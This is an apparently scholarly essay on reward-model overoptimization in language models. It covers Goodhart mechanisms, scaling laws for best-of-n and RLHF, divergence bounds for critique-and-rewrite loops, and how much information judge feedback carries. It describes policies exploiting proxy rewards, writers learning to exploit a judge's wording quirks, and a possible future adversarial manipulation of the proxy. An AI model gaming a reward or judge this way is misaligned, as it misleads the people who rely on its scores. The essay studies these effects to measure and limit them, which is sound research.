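Noise with heavier tails is one possible explanation for the fall, but an unlikely one, because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model of gold reward plus error. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect, but if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the gold reward's, the proxy and the gold reward are negatively correlated among the top proxy scores. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors have light tails, loosening the KL penalty lets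 the gold reward of the optimal policy grow without limit.

Gao and colleagues instead attribute most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches answers so unusual that the proxy's relationship to quality no longer holds. Suppose the landlord's critic has learned from ordinary notices, where longer ones tend to be more informative. It may then give its highest score to a three-page notice that is too long for most tenants to finish. *Embedded Agency* compares the two effects to interpolation and extrapolation and points out that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the proxy works well until the system is scaled up.

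A small model shows how this can produce the best-of-n law. Let $s$ be the length of a notice, on a scale where the base policy's lengths follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is simply $s$, while the gold reward is $as - bs^2$, with $b$ small. Among ordinary notices the squared term hardly matters, so a straight line looks like a good approximation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this type of failure, in which a model omits terms that are small in the data but large elsewhere. The exponentially reweighted policy raises the average of $s$ to $\sqrt{2}\,d$ without changing its spread, so the gold reward changes by

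$$\sqrt{2}\,a\,d - 2b\,d^2.$$

This is the best-of-n formula with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}\,a$ and $\beta = 2b$. True quality can rise and then fall just because the proxy misses a single curve in the relationship between length and quality. The model does not explain why the reinforcement learning formula has a logarithm in place of the second $d$.

The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In the causal case, length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer would not improve it. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. Adversarial Goodhart would require the policy to actively manipulate the proxy. They thought the models of 2022 could not do this, and warned that their laws might break down once models could.

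### Comparing methods, model sizes and penalties

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the gold reward rose and then fell at much larger KL divergences under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the base policy. In reinforcement learning, each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Because of this difference, the paper warns against comparing methods by KL divergence.

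Proxy reward was a better basis for comparing best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because the two methods had fairly similar gold rewards at the same proxy reward. The match was imperfect, since reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters, which gave better answers to begin with and so gained less from optimization. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same, so the stronger model did not seem to find the proxy's flaws sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards.

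A KL penalty did not help either, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point, whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. However, Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given divergence, though it requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues also saw signs that their result was sensitive to the training settings, so it remains unclear whether the penalty helps.

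The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before training has gone through the data once.

### Training in several rounds

Developers often collect new human feedback during training and use it to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much this should help. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. If every round follows the same law, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the distances add up, the total gain is

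$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

The extra rounds add $\beta d \ln k$ to the predicted true quality. They reduce the loss from extremal errors but don't change $\alpha$, so the regressional part stays the same. The prediction cannot hold for very large $k$, because each round is then too short for the formula to apply.

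Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters, using proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and a gold reward model of 7 billion. After one round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and ended up below zero, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at large divergences. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every variant.

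The diminishing returns are consistent with a logarithm, but the experiment does not support the reasoning behind that prediction. The most successful variant pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the base model each time, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. Its improvement came from a better reward model, whereas $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants in the formula. The variant that carried each round's policy into the next was closer to the formula's assumptions but performed badly. Later rounds failed to repair the policy once it had overoptimized, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

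### How much preference data the proxy has seen

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied one. In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers suitable. A policy can use $M$ comparisons between answers to make its choice, and must stay within $K$ nats of the base policy. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

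$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit, $K$, is the familiar ceiling. The second follows from the number of answers compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The comparisons give the policy no information about other answers, so at best it can pick the highest-reward answer among those $2pM$. The expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $2pM$. Aouad and colleagues also constructed comparisons and a proxy for which the gain grows at the same rate, so the bound cannot be much too high.

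For example, with 10,000 comparisons and if one answer in a hundred is suitable, the second limit takes over at a divergence of about 5.3 nats, which best-of-n reaches at around 550 drafts. Beyond that point, optimizing further cannot raise the limit on the gain. Doubling the data moves the crossover up by only about 0.7 nats.

The theorem does not imply that the gold reward falls after that point. If the proxy were the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, the two would have the same average under any policy that relied on those comparisons, and the gold reward would level off. It can fall only if the proxy is a worse estimate than the comparisons allow, for instance because it extrapolates a pattern too far.

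The proof assumes that the base policy's choice among answers that suit the prompt is statistically independent of how good they are. On average, the base policy therefore does no better than a random suitable answer, and all of the optimized policy's information about quality has to come from the $M$ comparisons. Real language models violate this assumption. A chat model has already learned to favour good answers, and a reward model built on a pretrained network contains a good deal of information about writing before it is trained on any comparisons. The limit from $K$ holds without the assumption, as long as $\sigma$ describes the rewards of answers that the base policy actually gives. The limit from $M$ no longer holds, because a policy with another source of information can pick good answers that never appeared in a comparison.

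To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n achieved at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\ln M}$ line explained 98.9% for the middle proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Simulating the exponentially reweighted policy gave nearly the same results as best-of-n. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the preference labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

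These results show convincingly that extra data has steeply diminishing returns, but the exact form is less certain. A line in $\ln M$, without the square root, explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels were noisy. The square root was significantly better only for the larger proxies. The experiment used no human ratings or reinforcement learning.

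### Curves with other shapes

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the gold reward can change as n increases: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They call the third "reward grokking".

The shape depends on how the gold reward varies along the proxy's ranking of drafts. If $g(u)$ is the average gold reward of drafts at rank $u$, best-of-n achieves

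$$\int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

In one example, the gold reward at proxy rank $u$, $g(u)$, is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. It rises until rank 0.92, then drops to zero at the very top. If the peak is scaled to 1, the average gold reward is 0.19 for a single draft, rises to 0.68 for the best of 12 or 13 drafts, and falls to 0.32 for the best of 80. The best number of drafts corresponds to only about 1.6 nats of KL divergence.

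Increasing n steadily moves weight towards the top of the ranking, so the curve cannot change direction more often than $g$ does. It can still turn more than once, so Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that it turns at most once for any bounded gold reward is false. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for drafts between ranks 0.5 and 0.9 and for the top thousandth, and 0 for all others. The average is 0.40 for one draft and 0.61 for the best of three. It drops to 0.05 at around 45 drafts, then recovers to 0.63 at 1,000. Finding one peak therefore doesn't establish what happens at larger n, unless the gold reward itself turns only once along the ranking.

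*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites this work as showing that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods. That overstates the result, since two of the four shapes never change direction.

Khalaf and colleagues report every shape except the steady rise in their own experiments. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either accurate labels or 25% noise. They then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts, each with 12,600 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The rise and fall in gold reward was more pronounced when the labels were noisy or the data scarce. In some runs the gold reward fell from the first increase in n, so the best policy was to ignore the proxy. In others it fell or stayed flat for small and medium n, then suddenly improved.

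In a separate test, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ordering among the best ones, leaving the rest accurate. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, best-of-n began to fall behind soft best-of-n at about 50 drafts. With well-chosen settings, the soft version achieved about 10% more gold reward.

The rise and fall also appears with a more recent reward model when the gold reward is whether the answer is correct. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to select answers to MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. As the number of candidate answers, n, went from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then fell, while the proxy reward rose sharply. The paper's own method improves an answer in up to eight steps, guided by the reward model's gradients, and its proxy reward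 rose moderately before levelling off. These steps involve no written criticism. Gao, Wolf, Aouad, Khalaf and their colleagues did not test refinement loops either, so all of these curves describe selection, reweighting or training.

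## The distribution a refinement loop samples from

Each run of a refinement loop produces its own history of drafts and critiques, and the last rewrite depends on that history. The probability that the loop returns a particular text is therefore an average over all the histories that could have come before it. Write $h$ for a history, $q(h)$ for its probability, and $q(y \mid h)$ for the probability that the last rewriting step produces the text $y$ when its prompt contains $h$. The loop's final answers then follow the distribution

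$$q(y) = \sum_h q(h)\, q(y \mid h).$$

After one round, the history is a draft and a critique, and $q(h)$ is the base policy's probability for the draft times the judge's probability for the critique. Each further round multiplies in the probabilities of one more rewrite and one more critique.

Suppose notices about a water shut-off differ only in whether they give its hours, and one first draft in ten gives them. The critic flags every draft without hours, and the model then invents hours half of the time. Drafts that already give hours keep them. After one rewrite, the share with hours is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$.

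For real text, the sum has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2000}$ possible drafts of 400 tokens, and each could attract many different critiques. Running the loop produces samples from $q$ but does not reveal how probable they were. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) met this problem in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, where they trained GPT-3 on summaries that a model had rewritten in response to human feedback. They needed the value of the one-round sum to weight each summary in training. Since they could only draw samples, they assumed that every rewritten summary was equally probable.

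There is also no formula, like the one for best-of-n, that gives the divergence from the number of rounds alone, because each rewrite depends on the wording of the drafts and critiques.

### Why counting drafts fails

If the landlord chose between two first drafts, notices with hours would become at most twice as common. The single rewrite raised their share from 10% to 55%, making them 5.5 times as common. Best-of-n would need seven or eight drafts to match that, even with a critic who cared only about hours. The rewrite's shift is 0.63 nats, compared with the 0.19 that the best-of-n formula gives for n = 2.

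The formula fails because the model generates the rewrite from a changed prompt. Once the prompt contains a complaint that the notice omits the hours, a version that the base policy rarely writes can become the usual response.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this property in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*. Their model proposes an action, criticises it by predicting what will happen next, and revises it. Training then teaches the model to take the revised action straight away. The researchers write that the revision step "can propose actions that are unlikely under the base policy". In one example, the model is playing twenty questions and the hidden object is a raisin. It knows that the object is a fruit, not red, and often found in salads, and it plans to ask whether the fruit is green. In its critique, the model notes that going through the colours one by one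 ignores taste and size. The revised question is whether the fruit is common in fruit salad.

The examples come without probabilities, and a low probability would be weak evidence because any particular long answer is unlikely. At one nat per token, the base policy gives a typical 400-token answer a probability of about $e^{-400}$. The relevant quantity is the ratio of an answer's probability under the loop to its probability under the base policy.

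A comparison in the same paper is better evidence. Hong and colleagues replaced revision with selection, sampling several actions from the base policy and training on the one with the highest value. On simulated retail customer service, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.42 with revision and 0.29 with selection. The gap was smaller for the larger QwQ-32B, which scored 0.56 with revision and 0.51 with selection. On hard mathematics problems, the small model scored about 56% with either method. We would expect the retail results if revision finds good actions that a modest number of samples misses. However, the scores were measured after training, so we can't tell from them how far the revised actions were from the base policy.

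### Marginal and conditional divergence

The quantity of interest is the marginal divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which compares the loop's final answers with the base policy's. It requires $q(y)$, which is out of reach. But the model can report $q(y \mid h)$, the probability of the final answer given the history that actually occurred. Using that probability instead, and averaging over runs, gives the conditional divergence:

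$$\sum_h q(h) \sum_y q(y \mid h)\, \ln \frac{q(y \mid h)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

To relate the two, multiply and divide by $q(y)$ inside the logarithm:

$$\ln \frac{q(y \mid h)}{\pi_0(y)} = \ln \frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \ln \frac{q(y \mid h)}{q(y)}.$$

Now average both sides over histories and final answers. The left side becomes the conditional divergence. The first term on the right does not involve the history, so it averages to the marginal divergence. The last term averages to the mutual information between the history and the final answer, which is the number of nats that knowing one reveals about the other. Therefore

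$$\text{conditional divergence} = \text{marginal divergence} + \text{mutual information}.$$

Mutual information is the average KL divergence between $q(y \mid h)$ and $q(y)$, so it is never negative. The conditional divergence is therefore an upper bound on the marginal divergence. The two are equal only if the final answer has the same distribution for every history.

In the example with the hours, a first draft that gives hours always leads to a notice with hours, a divergence of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. A first draft without hours leads to a notice with hours half the time, a divergence of 0.51 nats. Weighting these divergences by the probabilities of the two kinds of first draft, 0.1 and 0.9, gives a conditional divergence of 0.69 nats, of which 0.63 is marginal divergence and 0.06 is mutual information.

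Researchers use similar bounds for diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly changing the whole sequence. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) proves that the divergence between complete generation paths is at least as large as the divergence between final texts, and uses the path divergence as a tractable substitute. *Forward-Free Diffusion Language Models with BPTT-Free Looped Refinement* (2026) has a comparable result for refinement steps learned in training.

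### Two scoring passes

Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can estimate the conditional divergence. After a run, they feed the final answer back to the model twice, first after the full prompt of the last rewriting step and then after the original request alone. The model generates no new text in either pass and only computes the log probability of each token in the answer. The estimate is the answer's total log probability in the first pass minus its total in the second, averaged over many runs.

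Working token by token involves no approximation, because the probability ratio for a whole answer is exactly the product of the ratios for its tokens (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*). Both passes must use the sampling settings of the original run. The method is harder to apply if the model reasons privately before it answers, because the probability of the answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

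Song and colleagues measured this log ratio on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the critiques. The log ratio averaged 142 nats per answer, so a typical second attempt was more than $10^{61}$ times as likely after the critique as before it. The average per token was only 0.129 nats, which implies that the total accumulated over about 1,100 tokens per answer.

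The logarithm matters because a few extreme probability ratios can dominate an average that uses the ratios directly. Song and colleagues also tried weighting training examples by the ratios themselves, and training was less stable than without weights.

The two passes give a valid bound only if the loop returns its last rewrite after a fixed number of rounds. In best-of-64, for example, all 64 drafts come from the original request, so the two passes always agree and the estimate is zero, even though selection has moved the answers by 3.17 nats. A program that chooses among $N$ drafts returns any given combination of prompt and draft at most $N$ times as often as one that chooses at random, so adding $\ln N$ to the estimate restores the bound. The same correction applies to a loop that stops when the judge accepts a draft, because stopping also selects a draft. Self-Refine makes at most four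 rewrites, so it has at most five drafts to return and the correction is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats.

### A loop that copies its draft

A correction of 1.61 nats is much smaller than the error that copying can cause. If the model always returns its first draft word for word, the final answers have exactly the base policy's distribution, so the marginal divergence is zero. But given the history, the copied text is certain to be the final answer, so $q(y \mid h) = 1$. The log ratio is then $-\ln \pi_0(y)$, and its average over drafts is the entropy of the base policy. For 400-token answers with an entropy of one nat per token, that average is 400 nats.

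The identity still holds, with a marginal divergence of zero and mutual information of 400 nats. The history fully determines the final answer, so the conditional divergence is 400 nats even though the overall distribution of final answers has not moved.

Refinement loops do copy their earlier output in practice. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* that GPT-5.5, asked repeatedly to improve an abstract, usually reached a version that it returned unchanged. Hong and colleagues' revision prompt explicitly allows the model to copy its last action if that action was already the best one. Partial copying has a similar effect. If a model fixes one sentence and keeps the other 380 tokens, those tokens alone can add nearly 380 nats to the conditional divergence.

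The critique can also cause copying if it quotes the draft. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model to imitate how it behaves with feedback in the prompt. For each token of the model's first attempt at a mathematics problem, they computed the log ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. The ratio rose on correct steps when the critic repeated them verbatim, but tended to fall when the critic only wrote that a step was correct. Kara and Ersoy suspect the cause is induction heads, which are parts of a network that continue a repeated passage the way it continued before. Two critiques with the same verdict can therefore produce quite different conditional divergences.

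Copying makes the 142 nats from the AIME problems hard to interpret. Song and colleagues told the writer to produce a fresh solution without mentioning the earlier attempt, which should discourage copying but does not rule it out. In one of their examples from a different task, finding a path through a grid, the second attempt repeats the first step of the earlier one word for word. The marginal divergence on the AIME problems could be close to 142 nats or a small fraction of that.

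### The ceiling on the score

A loop's average score depends only on its final answers, so the ceiling on the reward gain, $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, uses the marginal divergence. The conditional divergence is at least as large, so it also gives a valid ceiling, but often one too high to be useful. For the loop that copies its draft, a conditional divergence of 400 nats would allow a gain of 28 standard deviations, although the actual gain is zero. The 142 nats from the AIME problems would allow a gain of almost 17. A measured gain also sets a minimum for the marginal divergence, and the conditional divergence, measured with two scoring passes, sets a maximum. The range between them may be very wide, and narrowing it requires other estimators.

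The marginal divergence also limits how far the proxy and gold rewards can separate. If the proxy is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any answer, the gains in proxy and gold reward can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ times the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. Mroueh uses this argument for best-of-n, but it holds however the answers were produced. Total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so at a marginal divergence of half a nat, a judge that is never off by more than two points can overstate the improvement by at most two points. The bound is weak if the judge is badly wrong about even a few answers, because $\varepsilon$ has to cover the largest error.

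### Movement from rewriting and movement in the score

Some of a loop's movement would happen under any instruction to rewrite. To separate it out in a one-round loop, score the final answer a third time, after a prompt that contains the same draft but replaces the critique with a neutral instruction such as "Please re-answer". With $n(y \mid h)$ for the resulting probability,

$$\ln \frac{q(y \mid h)}{\pi_0(y)} = \ln \frac{q(y \mid h)}{n(y \mid h)} + \ln \frac{n(y \mid h)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

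The first term on the right is the effect of the critique. Averaged over runs, it is never negative, and it bounds how far the loop's final answers can be from those of a loop with the neutral instruction. The second term is the effect of rewriting in general, including any copying that happens under both instructions. If the model copies its draft whatever the instruction, all 400 nats are in the second term. In longer loops, earlier critiques have already shaped the drafts, so a fair comparison needs a separate loop that uses neutral instructions from the start.

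Kara and Ersoy's examples show that feedback can change token probabilities throughout an attempt, not just around a mistake. They compared a complete reference solution with a critique that followed the model's own steps. The reference solution lowered the probability of nearly every token in the model's attempt, even when the attempt was correct, because it used different notation and phrasing. The critique lowered the probability mainly around the mistake. The plots cover single attempts, and the model reasoned at length with the feedback but not without it, so part of the difference may come from the reasoning mode. Still, when an attempt was already correct, a change in phrasing could not have raised a score that depends only on the answer.

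Song and colleagues replaced the critique with one sentence stating whether the writer's previous answer was correct. Training with full critiques gave better results in most comparisons, so the benefit did not come only from having a second try and knowing that the first had failed. They did not repeat the divergence measurement with the shorter feedback.

Not everything a critique causes affects the score. The judge who wants every answer in French moves the answers 13.8 nats or more through the critique alone. To isolate the movement that shows up in the score, write an answer's probability as the probability of its score times its probability among answers with that score. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the marginal divergence splits exactly:

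$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q_s\,\|\,\pi_{0,s}) + \sum_s q_s(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $q_s$ and $\pi_{0,s}$ are the distributions of scores under the loop and the base policy. The sum on the right is movement among answers with equal scores. For best-of-n it is zero, because the procedure ignores everything except the score. For the French loop it is the entire 13.8 nats if the translations keep their scores.

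The average score depends only on $q_s$, so the ceiling also holds with $\mathrm{KL}(q_s\,\|\,\pi_{0,s})$ in place of the full marginal divergence. For the French loop, this lowers the ceiling on the gain from more than five standard deviations to zero.

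## How much information about the reward the feedback carries

A refinement loop can aim at a score only if the writer has some information about what the judge rewards. If the writer starts with none, all of it has to come from the feedback, so the amount of information in the feedback limits how far the score can rise.

### A bound from data analysis

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) proves this limit for a problem in statistics. Suppose an analyst checks 2,000 genes for a link with weight loss and reports only the strongest correlation. That figure is probably too high, because it came out strongest partly by chance in this dataset. The possible bias depends on how much information about the noise in the data went into the choice.

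A writer who settles on a text after seeing a judge's feedback is in a similar position. The writer doesn't know which of many possible judges it faces, so the score $r(y)$ of a text $y$ is uncertain. Let $\mu(y)$ be the score that the writer would expect for that text before any feedback, and let $Y$ be the text that the loop returns. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(Y) - \mu(Y)] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

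where $I$ is the mutual information between the returned text and the judge's scores. Here $\sigma$ describes the writer's uncertainty about the score of a single text, which must have sub-Gaussian tails. If the writer knows nothing about the reward, $\mu(y)$ is the same for every text, and the left side is the loop's entire gain over the base policy. $I$ cannot exceed the information in the feedback, because the writer has no other source.

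The proof uses the inequality behind the ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, but applies it to scores instead of answers. Learning that the loop returned a particular text can shift that text's expected score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of the score before and after learning this. The average of $D$ over the texts the loop might return is at most $I$.

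The information bound also separates aimed movement from other movement. Averaged over the possible judges, the loop's marginal divergence is

$$I + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\bar q$ is the distribution of final answers when the runs for all possible judges are pooled. This is the identity from the previous section, with the judge in place of the history. $I$ is the movement that depends on the judge's tastes, and the rest would happen whatever the judge liked. If every possible judge asks for French, the translation adds at least 13.8 nats to the second term and nothing to $I$.

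Russo and Zou's original use of the bound is closer to overoptimization. In that use, the gold reward is fixed and only the judge's errors are random, and they average zero for each text. The bound then limits how much the judge overrates the final answer, and $I$ measures only information about the errors, which Russo and Zou call "bad information usage". A correct complaint that the notice omits the hours adds nothing to $I$ if the judge's errors are unrelated to true quality.

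### Five rounds of scores

Russo and Zou also proved that the total information is the sum of what each round adds to the earlier ones. A score from 1 to 10 can add at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, so five rounds carry at most 11.5 nats.

Counting the possible score sequences gives the same answer. Five ten-point scores can form 100,000 sequences. Once the writer's random choices are fixed, each sequence leads to one final text, so there are at most 100,000 possible final texts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses a similar idea to give guarantees for any analysis whose output fits in a short description. At 11.5 nats, the bound allows a gain of 4.8 standard deviations, while the best of 100,000 independent drafts with normally distributed scores averages about 4.4.

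Real loops use much less of this capacity, partly because a score describes a draft the writer already has. If the scores of different texts were unrelated, five scores would only help the writer choose among the five drafts, for a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations. Russo and Zou give an extreme example in which an analyst uses the value of one estimate to choose which of many unrelated estimates to report. This choice uses a great deal of information but introduces no bias. To use a score to improve the next draft, the writer has to work out what caused the score.

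Judges also use only part of the scale. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer. Good answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, and with some judges even the worse answers averaged between 7 and 8. When GPT-4 preferred one of two answers, the judges still gave both the same mark in 23% to 48% of cases, depending on the judge. Repeated ratings of the same answer matched its most common rating only 40% to 80% of the time.

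Suppose a judge's usual mark is 7 for a quarter of drafts, 8 for half and 9 for a quarter. Each reported score equals the usual mark 70% of the time and is otherwise one point too high or too low. The reported scores have an entropy of 1.30 nats, but 0.82 of that is noise, so each round carries 0.48 nats of information about the usual mark. Five rounds carry at most 2.4 nats, equivalent to choosing among 11 drafts instead of 100,000.

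Russo and Zou recommend adding noise to the answers an analyst gets from data. In their model, when an analyst gets exact answers to $k$ successive questions about the same data, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k}$. Adding a little more noise to each answer than to the one before limits the growth to $k^{1/4}$. The designer of a loop could similarly add noise to the scores that the writer sees, though this would make the feedback less useful.

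A judge's score leaves out some of its assessment. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that reporting only the most likely score discards the judge's uncertainty. A judge that gives 7 a probability of 55% and 8 a probability of 45% reports the same 7 as a judge that gives them 95% and 5%. Girrbach and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores by their probabilities, which would give 7.45 and 7.05 here. This improved accuracy at picking the better of two answers by up to 5 percentage points. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a few dozen features of two judges' internal activity, and the classifiers usually agreed with expert ratings better than the judges' own scores did. Finer scores make a better judge, but they also raise the limit on how much optimization pressure a refinement loop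 can apply.

The information the feedback carries may be unrelated to quality. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items with two equivalent wordings of the instruction. Rewording changed their verdicts more often than repeating the identical prompt did, and the effect was largest when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5. A loop normally keeps one wording, so any quirk the wording causes stays the same from round to round, and the writer could learn to exploit it.

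### Locating the fault

A written critique can hold far more information than a score. Fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 576 nats, although most of that would be choices of phrasing. Unlike a score, a critique can also locate the fault, which matters more than the extra capacity.

Suppose a notice has ten features, such as whether it apologises or names someone to call, and each can go one of two ways. The judge wants each feature one particular way and scores a notice by how many are right. The writer doesn't know the judge's preferences, and its first drafts get each feature right half the time, independently of the others. One draft in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ is therefore perfect. Best-of-1,024 finds a perfect notice with probability

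$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1024} \approx 63\%.$$

Its answers get 9.6 features right on average and lie 5.4 nats from the base policy.

If the judge names one wrong feature per round and the writer changes only that feature, the loop always ends with a perfect notice. A first draft has five faults on average, so the loop takes five repairs on average and never more than ten. The base policy writes a perfect notice 1 time in 1,024, so the final answers are $\ln 1{,}024$, or 6.9 nats, from the base policy.

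All 6.9 nats are information about the judge, since the writer had to learn ten preferences worth $\ln 2$ nats each. The information bound allows a gain of 5.9 points, and the loop gains 5. The loop averages five complaints and a final approval, so each message carries about 1.2 nats on average, roughly half of what a ten-point score could carry. The critiques work well in this example because all of their information is about which edit to make.

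Scores alone can lead to the same notice, but more slowly. The writer changes one feature at a time, keeping the change if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. This takes about ten rewrites. But if the judge reports only whether the notice is perfect, the first failure rules out just one of 1,024 combinations and carries less than 0.01 nats of information. Even a writer who never repeats a combination needs about 512 attempts on average.

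Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) compared kinds of feedback in *Feedback Descent*, a loop that keeps the best text so far and shows the writer all past critiques. In one test, a language model designed molecules for six protein targets, and a program scored each molecule's predicted binding strength and suitability as a drug.

| Feedback to the writer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Written feedback | 9.91 |
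| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None (best-of-n) | 8.13 |
| Written feedback about other molecules | 7.81 |

Better-or-worse verdicts could carry up to 693 nats over the 1,000 steps of a main run. On average they helped barely more than no feedback, so most of that capacity must have gone unused. Mismatched feedback did worse than no feedback, which shows that the content of the critiques mattered, not just the repeated rewriting. However, the written feedback included comparisons with known active compounds, so part of its advantage may have come from outside knowledge of chemistry.

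### The search-complexity argument

In work on training, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* that critiques exponentially shrink the search for a correct solution. Their method, Critique-GRPO, has a model revise failed solutions using critiques, then trains it on both the first attempts and the revisions.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a problem in which a solution has $L$ steps with $S$ options at each, and only one sequence is correct. It measures difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the reward of each attempt is still uncertain after the feedback on all the earlier ones.

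| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows like | Ten steps, ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | $S^L$ | 10 billion |
| Position of the first mistake | $S \times L$ | 100 |
| Position and correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 10 |
| The complete solution | constant | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the difficulty $d$ as the number of candidates to search, so the chance of success in $M$ attempts is about $1 - e^{-M/d}$. In the example with ten steps, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed if the critic located the first mistake each time, but the chance would be one in ten million if it gave only a right-or-wrong verdict.

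The exponential gap depends on an all-or-nothing reward. In the notice example, a score that counted correct features cut the search from about 512 attempts to about ten without any critique. The calculation also ignores the base policy, which may already favour the correct steps. Xu and colleagues note that their measure is not a lower bound on difficulty, because some problems are easy even when the measure is infinite.

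Their theory also assumes that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that no false account of the task fits the feedback better on average than the true one. Self-generated critiques often don't meet this assumption, and faulty feedback caused most of the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined.

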